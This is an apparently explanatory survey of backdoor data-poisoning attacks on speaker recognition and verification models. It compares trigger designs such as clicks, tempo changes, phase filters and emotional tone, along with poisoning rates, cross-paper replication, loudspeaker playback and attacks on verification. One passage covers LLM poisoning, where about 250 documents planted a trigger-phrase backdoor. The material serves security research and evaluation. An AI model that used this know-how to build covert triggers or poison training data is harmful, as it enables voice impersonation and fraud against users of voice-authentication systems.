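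Huang and colleagues tested their attack on one English and one Mandarin dataset, with a poisoning rate of 0.8%. Its success rate ranged from 85.7% to 92.1% over four networks and averaged 89.3%, compared with 82.3% for the 2025 method. Two simple triggers, an ultrasonic sound and a single tone, averaged only 43.0% and 47.8%, even though Huang and colleagues had adapted them to true labels with a standard optimisation method. If the 0.8% refers to the whole training set, it equals about 40% of an average speaker's recordings, so the attacker would need access to much of the target's data.

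The improvement also depends on the practice model. In a test on spoken commands, the attack succeeded 88% to 91% of the time when the practice and victim models had the same design, and 77% to 84% when their designs differed. Huang and colleagues need the features that the practice model computes for each recording, but not the model's gradients.

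## What kinds of change to a recording can act as a trigger?

A trigger has to be consistent across the poisoned recordings, rare in ordinary speech and still present after the victim has processed the audio. Changes as different as a keyboard click and a sad tone of voice have met these conditions.

### Added sounds

The simplest kind of trigger is a fixed sound $\epsilon$ mixed into the recording:

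$$g(x) = x + \epsilon$$

Fortier and colleagues used clicks from everyday objects such as pens, keyboards and computer mice. In the main experiments, each click was as loud as the average speech in the training set, so the attack relied on an audible click seeming plausible. In another experiment, the clicks in the training data varied from about half to twice the energy of the speech. The single-target attack then succeeded 84.8% of the time with the quietest test clicks and 93.3% with the loudest.

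Other groups have chosen sounds that a listener would expect in the background. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that used birdsong, footsteps and ambient noise. Such sounds are unrelated to the speech, which makes them easier to remove. Voice activity detection, which finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, reduced the effect of the triggers in one attack on a speech-to-text model.

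Ultrasound is inaudible, but it shows up clearly in a spectrogram and a user can filter it out, as Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*.

Speaking in a particular room can also be the trigger, as in an attack that Krčo and colleagues mention. The room adds delayed, weaker copies of the speaker's own voice, so the added sound depends on what the person says, and no fixed $\epsilon$ can describe it.

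### Changes to the speech itself

In *PaddingBack*, Ye and colleagues replaced the fixed sound with an operation on the recording, padding. They reasoned that data augmentation already teaches models to connect altered recordings with their labels, so a model should also be able to connect an alteration with a false label. They tried padding with silence, which is the same every time, and with material repeated from the recording itself, which is different every time. Both worked about equally well. The attack success rate on models without a backdoor was at most 0.07%, so padding alone does not make a model name the target.

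*Speed Master* compares two ways of making speech faster or slower. A speed change also shifts the pitch, so playing a recording at half speed doubles its length and lowers every frequency by an octave. A tempo change keeps the pitch the same. The software cuts the recording into short overlapping pieces, moves them closer together or further apart, and blends them where neighbouring pieces match best. Because the pitch doesn't shift, the model has less to learn from. When Ye and colleagues made speech only 10% faster, the tempo attack succeeded less than 90% of the time, whereas the size of the change made little difference to the speed attack.

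In their 2026 paper on modulation, Cai and colleagues made the loudness rise and fall slowly over the recording. If $A(t)$ is the rising and falling curve, the altered recording is

$$g(x)(t) = A(t)\,x(t)$$

The loudness curve is the same in every poisoned recording, but the resulting sound depends on the speech. The second trigger is supposed to vary the frequency of the speech instead. Its description is confusing because it also calls the operation multiplication by a slow wave in the time domain. That would change the loudness and hardly affect the pitch, so the two triggers may be more alike than their names suggest.

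The pitch attack in the 2023 paper by Cai and colleagues raises the pitch of the whole recording and then inserts a short, high sound at the loudest moment, where the speech helps to mask it. They tested it on models that recognise spoken words. On a ten-word dataset, raising the pitch alone gave attack success rates of 73% to 86% across four networks, and the full trigger gave 90% to 96%. A rise of one semitone was often too small for the networks to learn, and gave success rates of only 5% to 38%. They also trained a model on the full trigger and tested it with the raised pitch alone. The attack still succeeded 65% of the time, so the model had learned to respond to the raised pitch as well as to the inserted sound.

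A speaker's emotional tone can act as a trigger without any audio processing. In *EmoBack*, Schoof, Conti and colleagues (2024) used datasets of people speaking the same sentences in several emotional tones. They chose one tone, removed the target speaker's own recordings in that tone, and relabelled other people's recordings in it as the target's. On a dataset of ten Mandarin speakers, an ECAPA-TDNN model attributed up to 98.9% of recordings in a neutral tone to the target. Happy and surprised speech generally worked less well, and Schoof and colleagues suspect the models confused the two. If so, correctly labelled recordings of surprised speech would have weakened a trigger based on happy speech.

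Voice conversion changes a recording's timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and loudness, to that of another person. It suits attacks on word recognition, where the model should ignore who is talking, but a speaker recognition model should rely largely on timbre. If Ben's recording were converted to Ana's voice, even a clean model might answer "Ana", so that answer would not prove there was a backdoor. Converting the recording to a third person's voice would be a better test.

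*Pmeta-TLA*, a 2026 attack on models that recognise spoken commands, converts only some of the sounds in each recording. With a single converted voice as the trigger, it succeeded 97% to 99% of the time. Whether the converted sounds came at the beginning, middle or end made no significant difference. The attacker can also interfere with training, so a poison-only attacker might not do as well, especially against speaker recognition.

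### Phase: imposing a pattern or applying a filter

Some attacks alter a recording's phase because people hardly hear it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Recognition Using Phase-Injection Hidden Trigger* (2023) introduced one such attack, PhaseBack, which also exploits the fact that changing part of the frequency range affects the full length of the recording. According to Xiong and colleagues, PhaseBack sets the phase of selected components to predefined values, while a later attack, StealthPhase, replaces their phase with a pattern taken from a reference recording of speech. In both attacks, the selected components have the same phase in every poisoned recording.

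Xiong and colleagues' own attack, GDBACK, passes every poisoned recording through the same filter. Let $\phi_x(\omega)$ be the original phase at frequency $\omega$ and $\phi_y(\omega)$ the phase afterwards. The two approaches are

$$\text{imposed pattern: } \phi_y(\omega) = c(\omega), \qquad \text{shared filter: } \phi_y(\omega) = \phi_x(\omega) + \phi_A(\omega)$$

where $c(\omega)$ is the imposed pattern and $\phi_A(\omega)$ is the filter's contribution. Suppose that at one frequency Ben's recording has a phase of 20 degrees and Chloe's has 150. An imposed pattern might set both to 60 degrees. A filter that adds 60 degrees would change them to 80 and 210. The two recordings are still 130 degrees apart, and neither value would look suspicious without the original.

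The network never receives the original either, so it cannot calculate the difference. But the filter also delays each frequency by

$$\tau(\omega) = -\frac{d\phi_A}{d\omega}$$

and this delay is the same for every recording. In a sharp sound such as a "t", energy at many frequencies normally arrives almost together. After the filter, one band arrives late compared with its neighbours, whoever is talking and whatever they say. A network can learn to detect that lag without ever having the unfiltered version.

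Averaged over three networks and two datasets, GDBACK had an attack success rate of 97.0%, against 90.6% for PhaseBack and 76.1% for StealthPhase. This shows that a network can learn an operation as well as a fixed pattern, as the attacks based on speed and loudness also suggest. A defender who searches the training set for one identical fragment would miss an operation used as a trigger. The comparison does not prove that a filter is generally easier to learn than a pattern, because Xiong and colleagues tested each rival with only one choice of settings. In the *PaddingBack* experiments, which used twice the poisoning rate, PhaseBack succeeded about 99% of the time.

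### How do researchers judge whether people would notice?

The most common measure is a predicted quality score. UTMOS and NISQA are neural networks that learned from people's ratings of speech, and they estimate the average score that listeners would give a recording on a scale from 1 to 5. They do not need the unaltered version for comparison. Xiong and colleagues used both to compare seven attacks:

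| Trigger | Mean attack success rate | UTMOS | NISQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean speech) | – | 4.08 | 4.07 |
| GDBACK's phase filter | 97.0% | 4.03 | 4.08 |
| Padding | 65.3% | 3.99 | 4.04 |
| StealthPhase | 76.1% | 3.98 | 4.06 |
| PhaseBack | 90.6% | 3.92 | 3.78 |
| Slow changes in loudness | 83.6% | 3.64 | 3.97 |
| Change of speed | 97.9% | 3.53 | 3.73 |
| Raised pitch with an inserted sound | 99.9% | 1.29 | 1.85 |

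The pitch attack succeeded in at least 99.8% of cases with every network and dataset, but none of its recordings scored above 3 on UTMOS. The speed change also had a slightly higher average success rate than GDBACK, but it reduced sound quality. GDBACK's advantage is that it combines a high success rate with quality scores close to those of clean speech. Its NISQA score is slightly higher than that of clean speech, more likely because the measure is imprecise than because the sound improved.

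Strengthening a trigger usually makes it easier to learn but also easier to hear. When Cai and colleagues nearly tripled the range of their loudness changes, the attack success rate rose from 83–89% to 96–99%, but they warn that too much modulation can distort the audio. Choosing between speed and tempo involves a similar compromise. In *Speed Master*, 974 of 1,000 LibriSpeech samples scored above 3 on UTMOS before any change, 913 after a tempo change and 751 after a speed change.

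Human listeners and software can rate the same kind of trigger very differently. In the 2023 paper, ten people judged five samples from each attack and called 98% of the pitch attack's samples natural (49 of 50 answers, if each person judged all five). The same kind of trigger scored 1.29 on UTMOS in Xiong and colleagues' test. The material may explain part of the gap, since the panel heard single words about a second long, while Xiong and colleagues used three-second clips of continuous speech. They also made their own version of the attack, which may have sounded worse than the original. The panel rated none of the samples with ambient sounds or guitar effects as natural, so leniency alone doesn't explain its rating of the pitch attack.

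Cai and colleagues tested the two modulation attacks with both listeners and software. Thirty volunteers judged 90.6% of samples natural for the frequency version and 96.6% for the loudness version. (The paper's text puts both figures above 95%, which contradicts its table.) On UTMOS, 371 of 500 samples scored above 3 for the frequency version and 452 for the loudness version, compared with 483 for clean speech. The loudness version did better on both tests, but for each version, the share of samples scoring above 3 on UTMOS was lower than the share listeners judged natural.

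These panels were small, and their task was rather easy. A slowed voice can sound natural to someone who has never heard the speaker, and Ye and colleagues argue that such changes are hard to detect without a reference. A stricter test would play the original and altered recordings in random order and ask listeners which was which. Xiong and colleagues did not use a listening panel, so the claim that people would not notice GDBACK rests on software and on the ear's general insensitivity to phase.

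They did check whether the words remained intelligible. Whisper, a speech-to-text model, transcribed 1,000 test recordings with and without the trigger, and its word error rate rose only from 6.48% to 6.73%. The altered recordings also scored 0.993 out of 1 on a measure of intelligibility that compares each one with its original. These results suggest that the words stayed clear, but they are little evidence of whether a listener would notice the trigger, since a recording can contain a loud click or an oddly deep voice and still be easy to transcribe.

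### Could ordinary speech set off a backdoor?

Ye and colleagues argue that a change of speed will not arouse suspicion because people naturally talk at different speeds. But for the same reason, someone might activate the backdoor by accident. If the trigger is slowed speech, for example, the system might repeatedly misidentify a slow talker as the target speaker.

None of the speaker-recognition papers discussed here tested this by giving a backdoored model recordings of naturally fast or slow talkers. Benign accuracy limits how common accidental activations can be, because each one by someone other than the target counts as a mistake. In the LibriSpeech experiments in *Speed Master*, the backdoored models misidentified at most 1.1% of normal recordings, so accidental activations cannot have been more common than that. But the models had learned these speakers' voices from correctly labelled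 recordings at their usual pace, so the figure is of little use for predicting what happens when Ben is tired and speaks much more slowly than in any of his training recordings.

Natural speech would probably often fail to match the trigger, because software stretches the whole recording by the same factor, while people who slow down tend to lengthen pauses and vowels more than consonants. A change of speed also lowers the pitch by a fixed amount, which talking slowly does not. A tempo trigger leaves the pitch unchanged, so slow speech seems more likely to activate it by accident. The clearest risk is a recording that somebody has already slowed down, for example by changing the playback speed of a video, because it could match the trigger exactly.

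The trigger in *EmoBack* is a tone of voice, with nothing added to the recording, so ordinary speech can activate it by accident. When the trigger is neutral speech, the attack success rate is 98.9%, so the system will misidentify almost anyone who speaks neutrally. An owner would notice this at once. The published benign accuracy doesn't reflect these errors because Schoof and colleagues poisoned or deleted every recording in the trigger tone, which left only other tones in the clean test set.

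The closest evidence that a backdoor responds only to its own added sound comes from Fortier and colleagues' models with several backdoors, which almost never confused one click with another. But those models had to learn to tell clicks apart because each click was paired with a different name. Training with only one click doesn't require this, so the resulting model might respond to any similar noise. Nobody reports having tested such a model on recordings of ordinary typing.

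GDBACK seems less likely to be triggered by accident. Its backdoor hardly responded to filters at the wrong frequency, and when Xiong and colleagues passed normal recordings through random filters of the same general type, an ECAPA-TDNN model still identified the speaker correctly in 98.9% of the recordings.

Krčo and colleagues measured accidental activation directly, though in speech-to-text models and with an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Their trigger is one person's natural voice. The model is trained to output the attacker's text when that person speaks and to transcribe everyone else normally. When the target was the actor Judi Dench, the attack worked on 90.2% of her recordings with one model and 97.0% with another. The same models produced the attacker's text for 1.7% and 0% of recordings of other celebrities. A third model did so for 3.8% of the celebrity recordings and 0.3%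 of LibriSpeech. On FLEURS, a dataset not used in its training, the average was 26%, with large differences between training runs. The identification experiments described above took their normal test recordings from the same collections as their training data, so they could have missed a similar problem.

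## How much data must be poisoned, and how firm are the reported success rates?

Most of the attack success rates above are over 90%, but researchers reached them with poisoning rates from 0.6% to 10% and usually trained only one model per setting. When a different group repeats an attack, the success rate is often lower, sometimes much lower.

### Success rises quickly and then levels off

In *Speed Master*, Ye and colleagues trained RawNet3 on data with different shares of slowed speech. The attack worked well at poisoning rates of 0.4% and above. The tempo version, which leaves the pitch unchanged, needed 1.5%. When they sped speech up, the figures were 0.8% and 2%, respectively.

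Xiong and colleagues had to poison more of the data for their phase filter to work. At low poisoning rates it was weak for several combinations of network and dataset, at 5% it worked for all six, and higher rates added little. In *PaddingBack*, Ye and colleagues found that success on VoxCeleb1 hardly changed between 2% and 10%, so any steep rise probably occurs below the rates they tested. For the two modulation attacks of Cai and colleagues, success kept rising from 1% to 7%, while benign accuracy fell slightly. None of these groups defined what success rate counts as good, so the thresholds are approximate.

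Lowering the poisoning rate can make an attack succeed much less often. Ye and colleagues tested their older phase attack, PhaseBack, in two papers. It succeeded 98.7% to 99.5% of the time at a poisoning rate of 10% in *PaddingBack*, but only 69.7% to 88.3% of the time at 0.6% in *Speed Master*. The papers used the same networks and datasets, and their clean models' accuracies differ by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the set-ups were probably very similar. The lower rate therefore probably explains the drop, unless the group also changed the trigger. The change of speed still succeeded at least 98.9% of the time at 0.6%, so a rate that is ample for an easily learned trigger can be too low for a subtle one.

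The success of the attack that uses emotional tone also depends heavily on the poisoning rate. Schoof and colleagues saw it fall as low as 45.2%, with an x-vector network and English speech.

### Does the share matter, or the number of recordings?

A poisoning rate of 1% means ten recordings in a set of a thousand and 10,000 in a set of a million. Adding clean recordings lowers the rate but not the number of poisoned recordings, so it protects the dataset's owner only if the attack's success depends on the rate.

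For language models, the number of poisoned samples seems to matter far more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked on every size of model with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

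Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have cancelled out the dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

The number of poisoned examples is not always enough to predict success. Dataset size also seems to matter, especially when there are barely enough poisoned examples. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked models that match images with captions. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and three million examples. With 75, its strength stayed steady up to about a million examples and then fell.

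The small model with Ben and Ana suggests why. Suppose $n$ of $N$ training recordings contain the trigger and the label "Ana", and the software trains on batches of $B$ recordings with step size $\eta$. At the start, each triggered recording pulls the trigger's weight $w$ up with a gradient of almost 1, and the others don't affect it. An average step therefore raises $w$ by about $\eta n/N$. One pass through the data takes $N/B$ steps, so the total rise in one pass is

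$$\frac{N}{B}\cdot\eta\,\frac{n}{N} = \frac{\eta\, n}{B}$$

Adding clean recordings does not change how much $w$ grows per pass, because the larger number of steps offsets the smaller effect of each one.

This changes if training also penalises large weights. The penalty pulls $w$ down at every step, including the steps that clean recordings add, so the value $w$ settles at depends on the share $n/N$. The share also matters if the victim trains for a fixed number of steps instead of a fixed number of passes. In this model, the number of poisoned recordings determines how fast the backdoor grows, and the share can limit how strong it gets.

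Nobody appears to have tested whether success against speaker models depends on the number of poisoned recordings or their share by keeping the number fixed while adding clean recordings. In the nearest experiment, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a speaker verification model with the poisoning rate fixed at 15% and varied the number of speakers in the fine-tuning data. With 100 speakers, the trigger passed as 201 of 921 enrolled people. With 200 it passed as 245, with 300 as 862, and with 400 or more as all 921. The share alone therefore did not determine success. But the experiment can't show that the number of poisoned recordings did, because the number of clean recordings and the variety of voices increased with it.

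A rough comparison across papers also points towards the number:

- If the speed experiment used all of VoxCeleb1, its 0.4% was about 600 recordings.
- The single-target attack of Fortier and colleagues used 1,062 segments, or 0.85% of the training set.
- The 251 VoxCeleb1 speakers of Xiong and colleagues would have about 31,000 recordings, so 5% is about 1,500 if each recording supplied one clip.

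The poisoned shares differ by a factor of more than twelve, but the numbers of poisoned recordings differ by a factor of only about two and a half. This is only a hint, because the triggers also differ and 1,062 is just the number one group chose. *SPBA* (2025), which presents an attack on speech classifiers, is unusual in reporting numbers instead of rates. It lists 200 to 500 poisoned recordings per trigger for most of the attacks it compares.

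The figure of 250 documents is not a reliable guide for speech. The fine-tuning tests trained the language model on each example once, whereas Xiong and colleagues trained their networks on the whole set, including every poisoned clip, 30 times. A larger speaker dataset also usually contains more speakers, so the trigger has to override more voices.

### Do the attacks work on networks the attacker has never seen?

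Since a poison-only attacker doesn't know the victim's network, researchers fix one trigger and train several networks on the poisoned data. Xiong and colleagues used the same filter for three networks and two datasets, with success rates from 94.66% to 99.70%. They chose the filter's settings from tests with ECAPA-TDNN on LibriSpeech, so the other five combinations are a fair test of whether the attack works beyond that setup.

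In the same experiments, PhaseBack's success rate ranged from 65.34% for RawNet3 on VoxCeleb1 to 99.12% for ECAPA-TDNN on LibriSpeech. Testing it on only one model and dataset can therefore lead an attacker to greatly overestimate its success on another. GDBACK's success rate varied less than those of the other two phase attacks, and that of the attack based on raised pitch varied less still.

It would be tempting to conclude that RawNet3 resists PhaseBack. Other experiments contradict this:

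| PhaseBack on VoxCeleb1 | Poisoning rate | ECAPA-TDNN | RawNet3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 5% | 95.1% | 65.3% |
| Cai and colleagues | 5% | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| Ye and colleagues, *Speed Master* | 0.6% | 69.7% | 82.7% |

RawNet3 was the more vulnerable network in two of the three papers. The differences between networks are large within each paper but inconsistent across papers, so they are a poor reason to choose one design over another for safety.

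### Fifty targets and a headline figure

Fortier and colleagues write in their abstract that their attack targets up to 50 speakers at once, with success rates of "up to 95.04%". That figure is for the best of the 50 clicks in one training run, where the average was 68.92% and the worst was 54.34%. In the run where every click had the same volume in training and testing, the average was 65.98%.

For an attacker who wants to impersonate a particular person, the average is the more useful figure, because they would need a practice model to find out which click works best before attaching it to that person. Fortier and colleagues suspect that a network with many triggers to learn may treat the weaker ones as noise, but they did not test this.

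The average success rate for 50 targets is well below the 97.49% for a single target, but the number of targets may not explain the whole gap. The single-target figure comes from one click, which may have been easy to learn, and success varied widely between clicks in the other runs. Success also didn't fall steadily as targets were added. Averaged over all the volume settings, the attack succeeded 70.5% of the time with ten targets and 74.3% with 20. Training a separate single-target model for each click would separate the effect of the click from the effect of the number of targets.

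### The same attack in different papers

Researchers who propose a new attack usually compare it with older ones, and in doing so retest them. The ranges below cover all the networks and datasets in each paper.

| Attack | Tested by | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Ye and colleagues, *PaddingBack* | 10% | 98.8–99.9% |
| Padding | Xiong and colleagues | 5% | 25.6–83.0% |
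| PhaseBack | Ye and colleagues, *PaddingBack* | 10% | 98.7–99.5% |
| PhaseBack | Ye and colleagues, *Speed Master* | 0.6% | 69.7–88.3% |
| PhaseBack | Cai and colleagues | 5% | 63.2–86.2% |
| PhaseBack | Xiong and colleagues | 5% | 65.3–99.1% |
| Change of speed | Ye and colleagues, *Speed Master* | 0.6% | 98.9–99.6% |
| Change of speed | Cai and colleagues | 5% | 93.8–98.3% |
| Change of speed | Xiong and colleagues | 5% | 92.6–99.9% |
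| Slow changes in loudness | Cai and colleagues | 5% | 94.8–98.0% |
| Slow changes in loudness | Xiong and colleagues | 5% | 61.3–97.8% |

For each of the four attacks, the lowest reported success rate comes from a group that did not invent the attack. The speed-change attack holds up best, and the padding attack does worst.

The poisoning rate explains less of the variation in results than one might expect. Both retests of the speed attack used about eight times as much poison as the original, yet both produced some lower results. Both papers on the loudness attack used the same rate. The sharpest contrast is for PhaseBack. With nominally the same network (ECAPA-TDNN), dataset (LibriSpeech) and poisoning rate (5%), Cai and colleagues report a success rate of 65.8% and Xiong and colleagues report 99.1%.

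The case of padding is less clear. The retest halved the poisoning rate. In the original paper, the attack's success rate stayed flat between 2% and 10% poisoning, but that result came from a much larger dataset and may not apply to the new set-up. The original training set was 90% of VoxCeleb1, so even 2% meant about 2,800 poisoned recordings. The retest may have used only about 1,500, depending on how many clips each recording supplied, which would be fewer than for any model in the original curve. That difference would matter if success depends more on the number of poisoned recordings than on their share of the training set.

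A clean ECAPA-TDNN identifies the right VoxCeleb1 speaker in about 94.5% of recordings in *Speed Master*, 96.8% in Cai and colleagues' tests, and 75.1% in Xiong and colleagues' tests. Xiong and colleagues' model made the most mistakes even though it had only 251 speakers to choose from, while the target labels in *Speed Master* run up to 800. Their three-second clips and smaller training set may be the reason. A model that is worse at recognising voices might also be worse at learning triggers, but this cannot explain all the differences in attack success. On LibriSpeech, the clean RawNet3 models in *PaddingBack* and in the retest were both more than 99% accurate, yet the success rate of padding with silence fell from 99.7% in *PaddingBack* to 25.6% in the retest.

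Cropping removes padding and may also cut short a slow change in loudness, depending on whether the researchers add the trigger before or after cropping. Small differences in how researchers rebuild a trigger could also matter. In the retest, the padded recordings kept their original length, but the original description does not specify whether they should.

Tuning tends to favour the new attack. Xiong and colleagues tried many settings of their own filter but only one for each rival attack, which is normal practice. For the loudness attack they used the published settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain why its success rate on RawNet3 with LibriSpeech was 61.3%, against 96.6% in the original paper. GDBACK is recent, and no other group seems to have retested it.

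Some results do repeat. Two groups tested a trigger made of ambient sound that neither had invented, and it succeeded 97.8% to 99.4% of the time in *Speed Master* and 96.4% to 99.5% of the time in Cai and colleagues' experiments.

### How much would the results change in a second run?

Training starts from random weights and takes the recordings in random order, so two models trained on the same poisoned data can differ. The main tables of Xiong, Ye, Cai and Fortier and their colleagues give one figure per setting and no measure of this variation. The variation can be large, as it was across ten repeats of Li Xinyuan and colleagues' attack on spoken commands.

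Other researchers have shown that repeating experiments is feasible. Zhao and colleagues ran their comparisons of poisoning methods on speaker verification ten times, and Souly and colleagues trained three models for each setting. Carlini and Terzis trained eight, and found that the spread of results depends on the size of the network. They measured how similarly a model represents two triggered images. A network with 30 million parameters always scored between 5.1 and 5.9, but one with five million sometimes scored 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, so a single run of the smaller network could have suggested either a strong effect or a weak one.

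Tests with different target speakers partly substitute for repeated training runs, because each target requires a new model. In *Speed Master*, Ye and colleagues tried five further targets with RawNet3 on each dataset. The speed attack succeeded between 98.6% and 99.4% of the time in all ten cases, so the result is firm within their set-up.

GDBACK varied more across the five targets described earlier. Its average success rate was 98.2%, but the main table gives 99.70% for the same network and dataset, which matches the best of the five. The difference is small in practice but larger than many of the gaps that papers use to rank attacks.

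### Playing the trigger through a loudspeaker

In all the tests above, the researchers fed the altered file straight into the model. An attacker at a door or on a phone would have to play it aloud, and the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone would all change the sound.

Ye and colleagues played 100 recordings with altered tempo in a conference room and captured them with a portable recorder. The attack succeeded 90% of the time on both networks. To prepare for playback, they had added simulated room echo and noise during training. A poison-only attacker could add these to the poisoned recordings, but not to the rest of the victim's data.

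With only 100 recordings, chance alone leaves a good deal of uncertainty. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ recordings, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With $\hat p = 0.9$ and $n = 100$, the interval runs from 82.6% to 94.5%. It accounts for the choice of recordings but not for a different room, loudspeaker or training run, so the real uncertainty is wider.

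Cai and colleagues played their triggers through a computer speaker at the volume of normal conversation. The frequency version succeeded 83% of the time and the loudness version 81%, averaged over four networks. They do not say how many recordings they played, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for these figures. Since 83% lies inside the interval for the tempo attack, the playback tests don't show whether the frequency version or the tempo attack works better.

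Xiong and colleagues played 200 recordings for each network from a smartphone to a computer one metre away, in an ordinary room. They also report the result for direct input:

| Network | Direct input | After playback |
|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| x-vector | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| RawNet3 | 96.0% | 78.0% |

The rise for the x-vector network is a single recording and is not meaningful, but RawNet3's fall of 36 recordings is too large to put down to chance. Playback alters the phase that this trigger depends on, which may explain the fall because RawNet3 takes in the raw waveform, but Xiong and colleagues did not test this.

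None of the three groups reports how well the models recognised ordinary voices after playback. Xiong and colleagues' simulations suggest this could matter. When they gave an ECAPA-TDNN model test recordings with an added echo that took 0.8 seconds to die away, benign accuracy fell from 98.9% to 40.2%, but the attack still succeeded 82.0% of the time. With loud background music, benign accuracy was 28.7% and the attack success rate was 97.0%. A backdoor can therefore keep working when the system gets most ordinary recordings wrong, though its real users would probably notice such failures.

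The missing accuracy figures also leave the evidence for the backdoor incomplete. A model given a badly distorted recording still has to output a speaker, and it might favour the target even without the trigger. Playing the same recordings through the same loudspeaker without the trigger would show how often this happens. The padding and click attacks have not been tested by playback at all. Ye and colleagues expect that padding would need extra training to survive playback, and Fortier and colleagues warn that clicks recorded in a real room could vary more and work less well than the ones they added digitally.

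## Does relabelling also work against speaker verification?

The success rates in the previous section come from identification, where the target speaker is one of the answers the model can give. A bank that checks its callers' voices uses verification, and most of its customers enrol after training, so they have no label in the training data. Relabelling can still let an attacker in, but it works reliably only when the customer sounds very similar to somebody in the training data. Some papers report success against any customer, but their attackers need many attempts or more control over training, or the test is questionable.

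### Why no label can name the customer

Suppose a company trains a network on a poisoned collection in which Ana is the target speaker, then removes the final layer and with it the list of names. The backdoor remains, because the network has learned to place triggered recordings close to Ana's.

Dana, who is not in the collection, now enrols, and the system stores her average embedding $v$. An attacker who claims to be Dana and submits a triggered recording $g(x)$ passes only if

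$$\cos\big(f(g(x)),\, v\big) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the acceptance threshold. The attacker could not link the trigger to $v$, which did not exist during training. The trigger moves the recording towards Ana, so the result depends on how similar Dana's voice is to hers.

Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the triggered recording's embedding and Ana's, and $\beta$ the angle between Ana's and Dana's. If the part of the triggered embedding that is perpendicular to Ana's is also perpendicular to Dana's, the triggered recording's cosine similarity to Dana is $\cos\alpha\cos\beta$. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 20 degrees. If Dana is 30 degrees from Ana, the similarity is 0.81 and the attacker passes. If she is 60 degrees away, it is 0.47 and the attacker fails.

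Verification is also stricter because the system can reject everyone, whereas a closed-set model has to name somebody.

### One trigger for everybody, or one for each group of voices

Zhai and colleagues made the first attempt in 2020. They put the trigger under the names of all the training speakers instead of choosing a target speaker, hoping that a trigger that matched all of them would also match people who enrolled later.

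Relabelling with a single trigger either failed or made the model much less accurate. On TIMIT, the trigger never passed as an enrolled person. On VoxCeleb, with an early embedding network called d-vector, it passed 99.5% of the time, but the equal error rate rose from 12.0% to 21.1%. At the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent, the system would therefore also accept about one in five ordinary strangers.

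Conflicting labels can explain both results. Training pulls the trigger towards Ana in one file and towards Ben in another, while pushing Ana and Ben apart. In a small test with 15 speakers, Guo and colleagues found that a trigger tone labelled with every speaker's name ended up close to one speaker and hardly affected the others. Zhao and colleagues describe the opposite outcome, in which the shared trigger draws all the speakers' embeddings together and the model can no longer tell people apart.

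Zhai and colleagues therefore sorted the training speakers into 20 clusters of similar voices and gave each cluster its own tone. Each tone then had to match only a limited range of voices, and a new customer would probably resemble one of the clusters. With d-vector, the equal error rate rose by only one percentage point on each dataset, to 5.3% on TIMIT and 13.0% on VoxCeleb. The attack success rate ranged from 45% to 63.5% across networks and datasets. (The survey by Kamel and colleagues credits this attack with up to 98.9%, which is far above these results.)

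### What twenty attempts are worth

The attacker does not know which cluster Dana's voice belongs to, so they have to try the triggers one after another. Zhai and colleagues counted the attack as successful if any trigger in the series passed. The identification experiments allowed only one attempt per triggered recording.

Repeated attempts raise the success rate even without a backdoor. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of passing, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts passes is

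$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Chance probably explains little of the attack's reported 63.5% success rate. The clean d-vector model had an equal error rate of 4.3% on TIMIT, and at that threshold, 20 strangers who each tried once would have a 58% chance of getting at least one person in. But the attack uses tones, not ordinary voices, and in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the success rate against clean models was only 2.5% on TIMIT and 4.0% on VoxCeleb.

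The larger problem is that a bank would not allow 20 attempts. Suppose that 63.5% of customers are vulnerable, that exactly one of the 20 triggers works for each of them, and that the attacker picks triggers at random. With three attempts, the chance of success is $0.635 \times 3/20$, or 9.5%. With one attempt it is 3.2%, lower than the 5.3% chance that an ordinary stranger has at the poisoned model's equal-error threshold, so the attacker would do better to speak normally. The odds would improve if several triggers worked for the same customer, but the published success rate does not show how often this happened.

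The attack is also slow. Guo and colleagues estimate that a version with 40 six-second triggers would take four minutes to play.

Fortier and colleagues report that the cluster method did not succeed on VoxCeleb2, but give no figures. One reason may be that the clusters are larger. With 20 clusters, a trigger has to cover about 30 voices if the training set contains all 630 TIMIT speakers, but about 300 for VoxCeleb2's 5,994 speakers.

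### Choosing a target who sounds like the customer

Fortier and colleagues again used a fixed target label and tested how similar the target speaker and the enrolled person had to be for the attack to work. They trained an ECAPA-TDNN on poisoned VoxCeleb2 recordings and enrolled 1,211 speakers from VoxCeleb1. An impostor submitted a recording with a click, and the system compared it with one enrolled person, using a threshold set from normal recordings.

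In the first experiment, the researchers kept the 20 targets from their identification attack and paired each with the most similar enrolled speaker. The cosine similarities within these pairs ranged from 0.33 to 0.73. Most attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time, although attacks using the same poisoned data had succeeded 75.4% of the time on average in identification.

In the second experiment, they searched both collections for the 20 most similar pairs of speakers, with similarities from 0.75 to 0.98, and used the training speaker in each pair as the target. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time for several pairs above 0.80, but failed for others. Fortier and colleagues suggest that some clicks may have been weaker triggers. The equal error rate on normal recordings rose only slightly, from 2.38% to 2.55% in this experiment and to 2.61% in the first.

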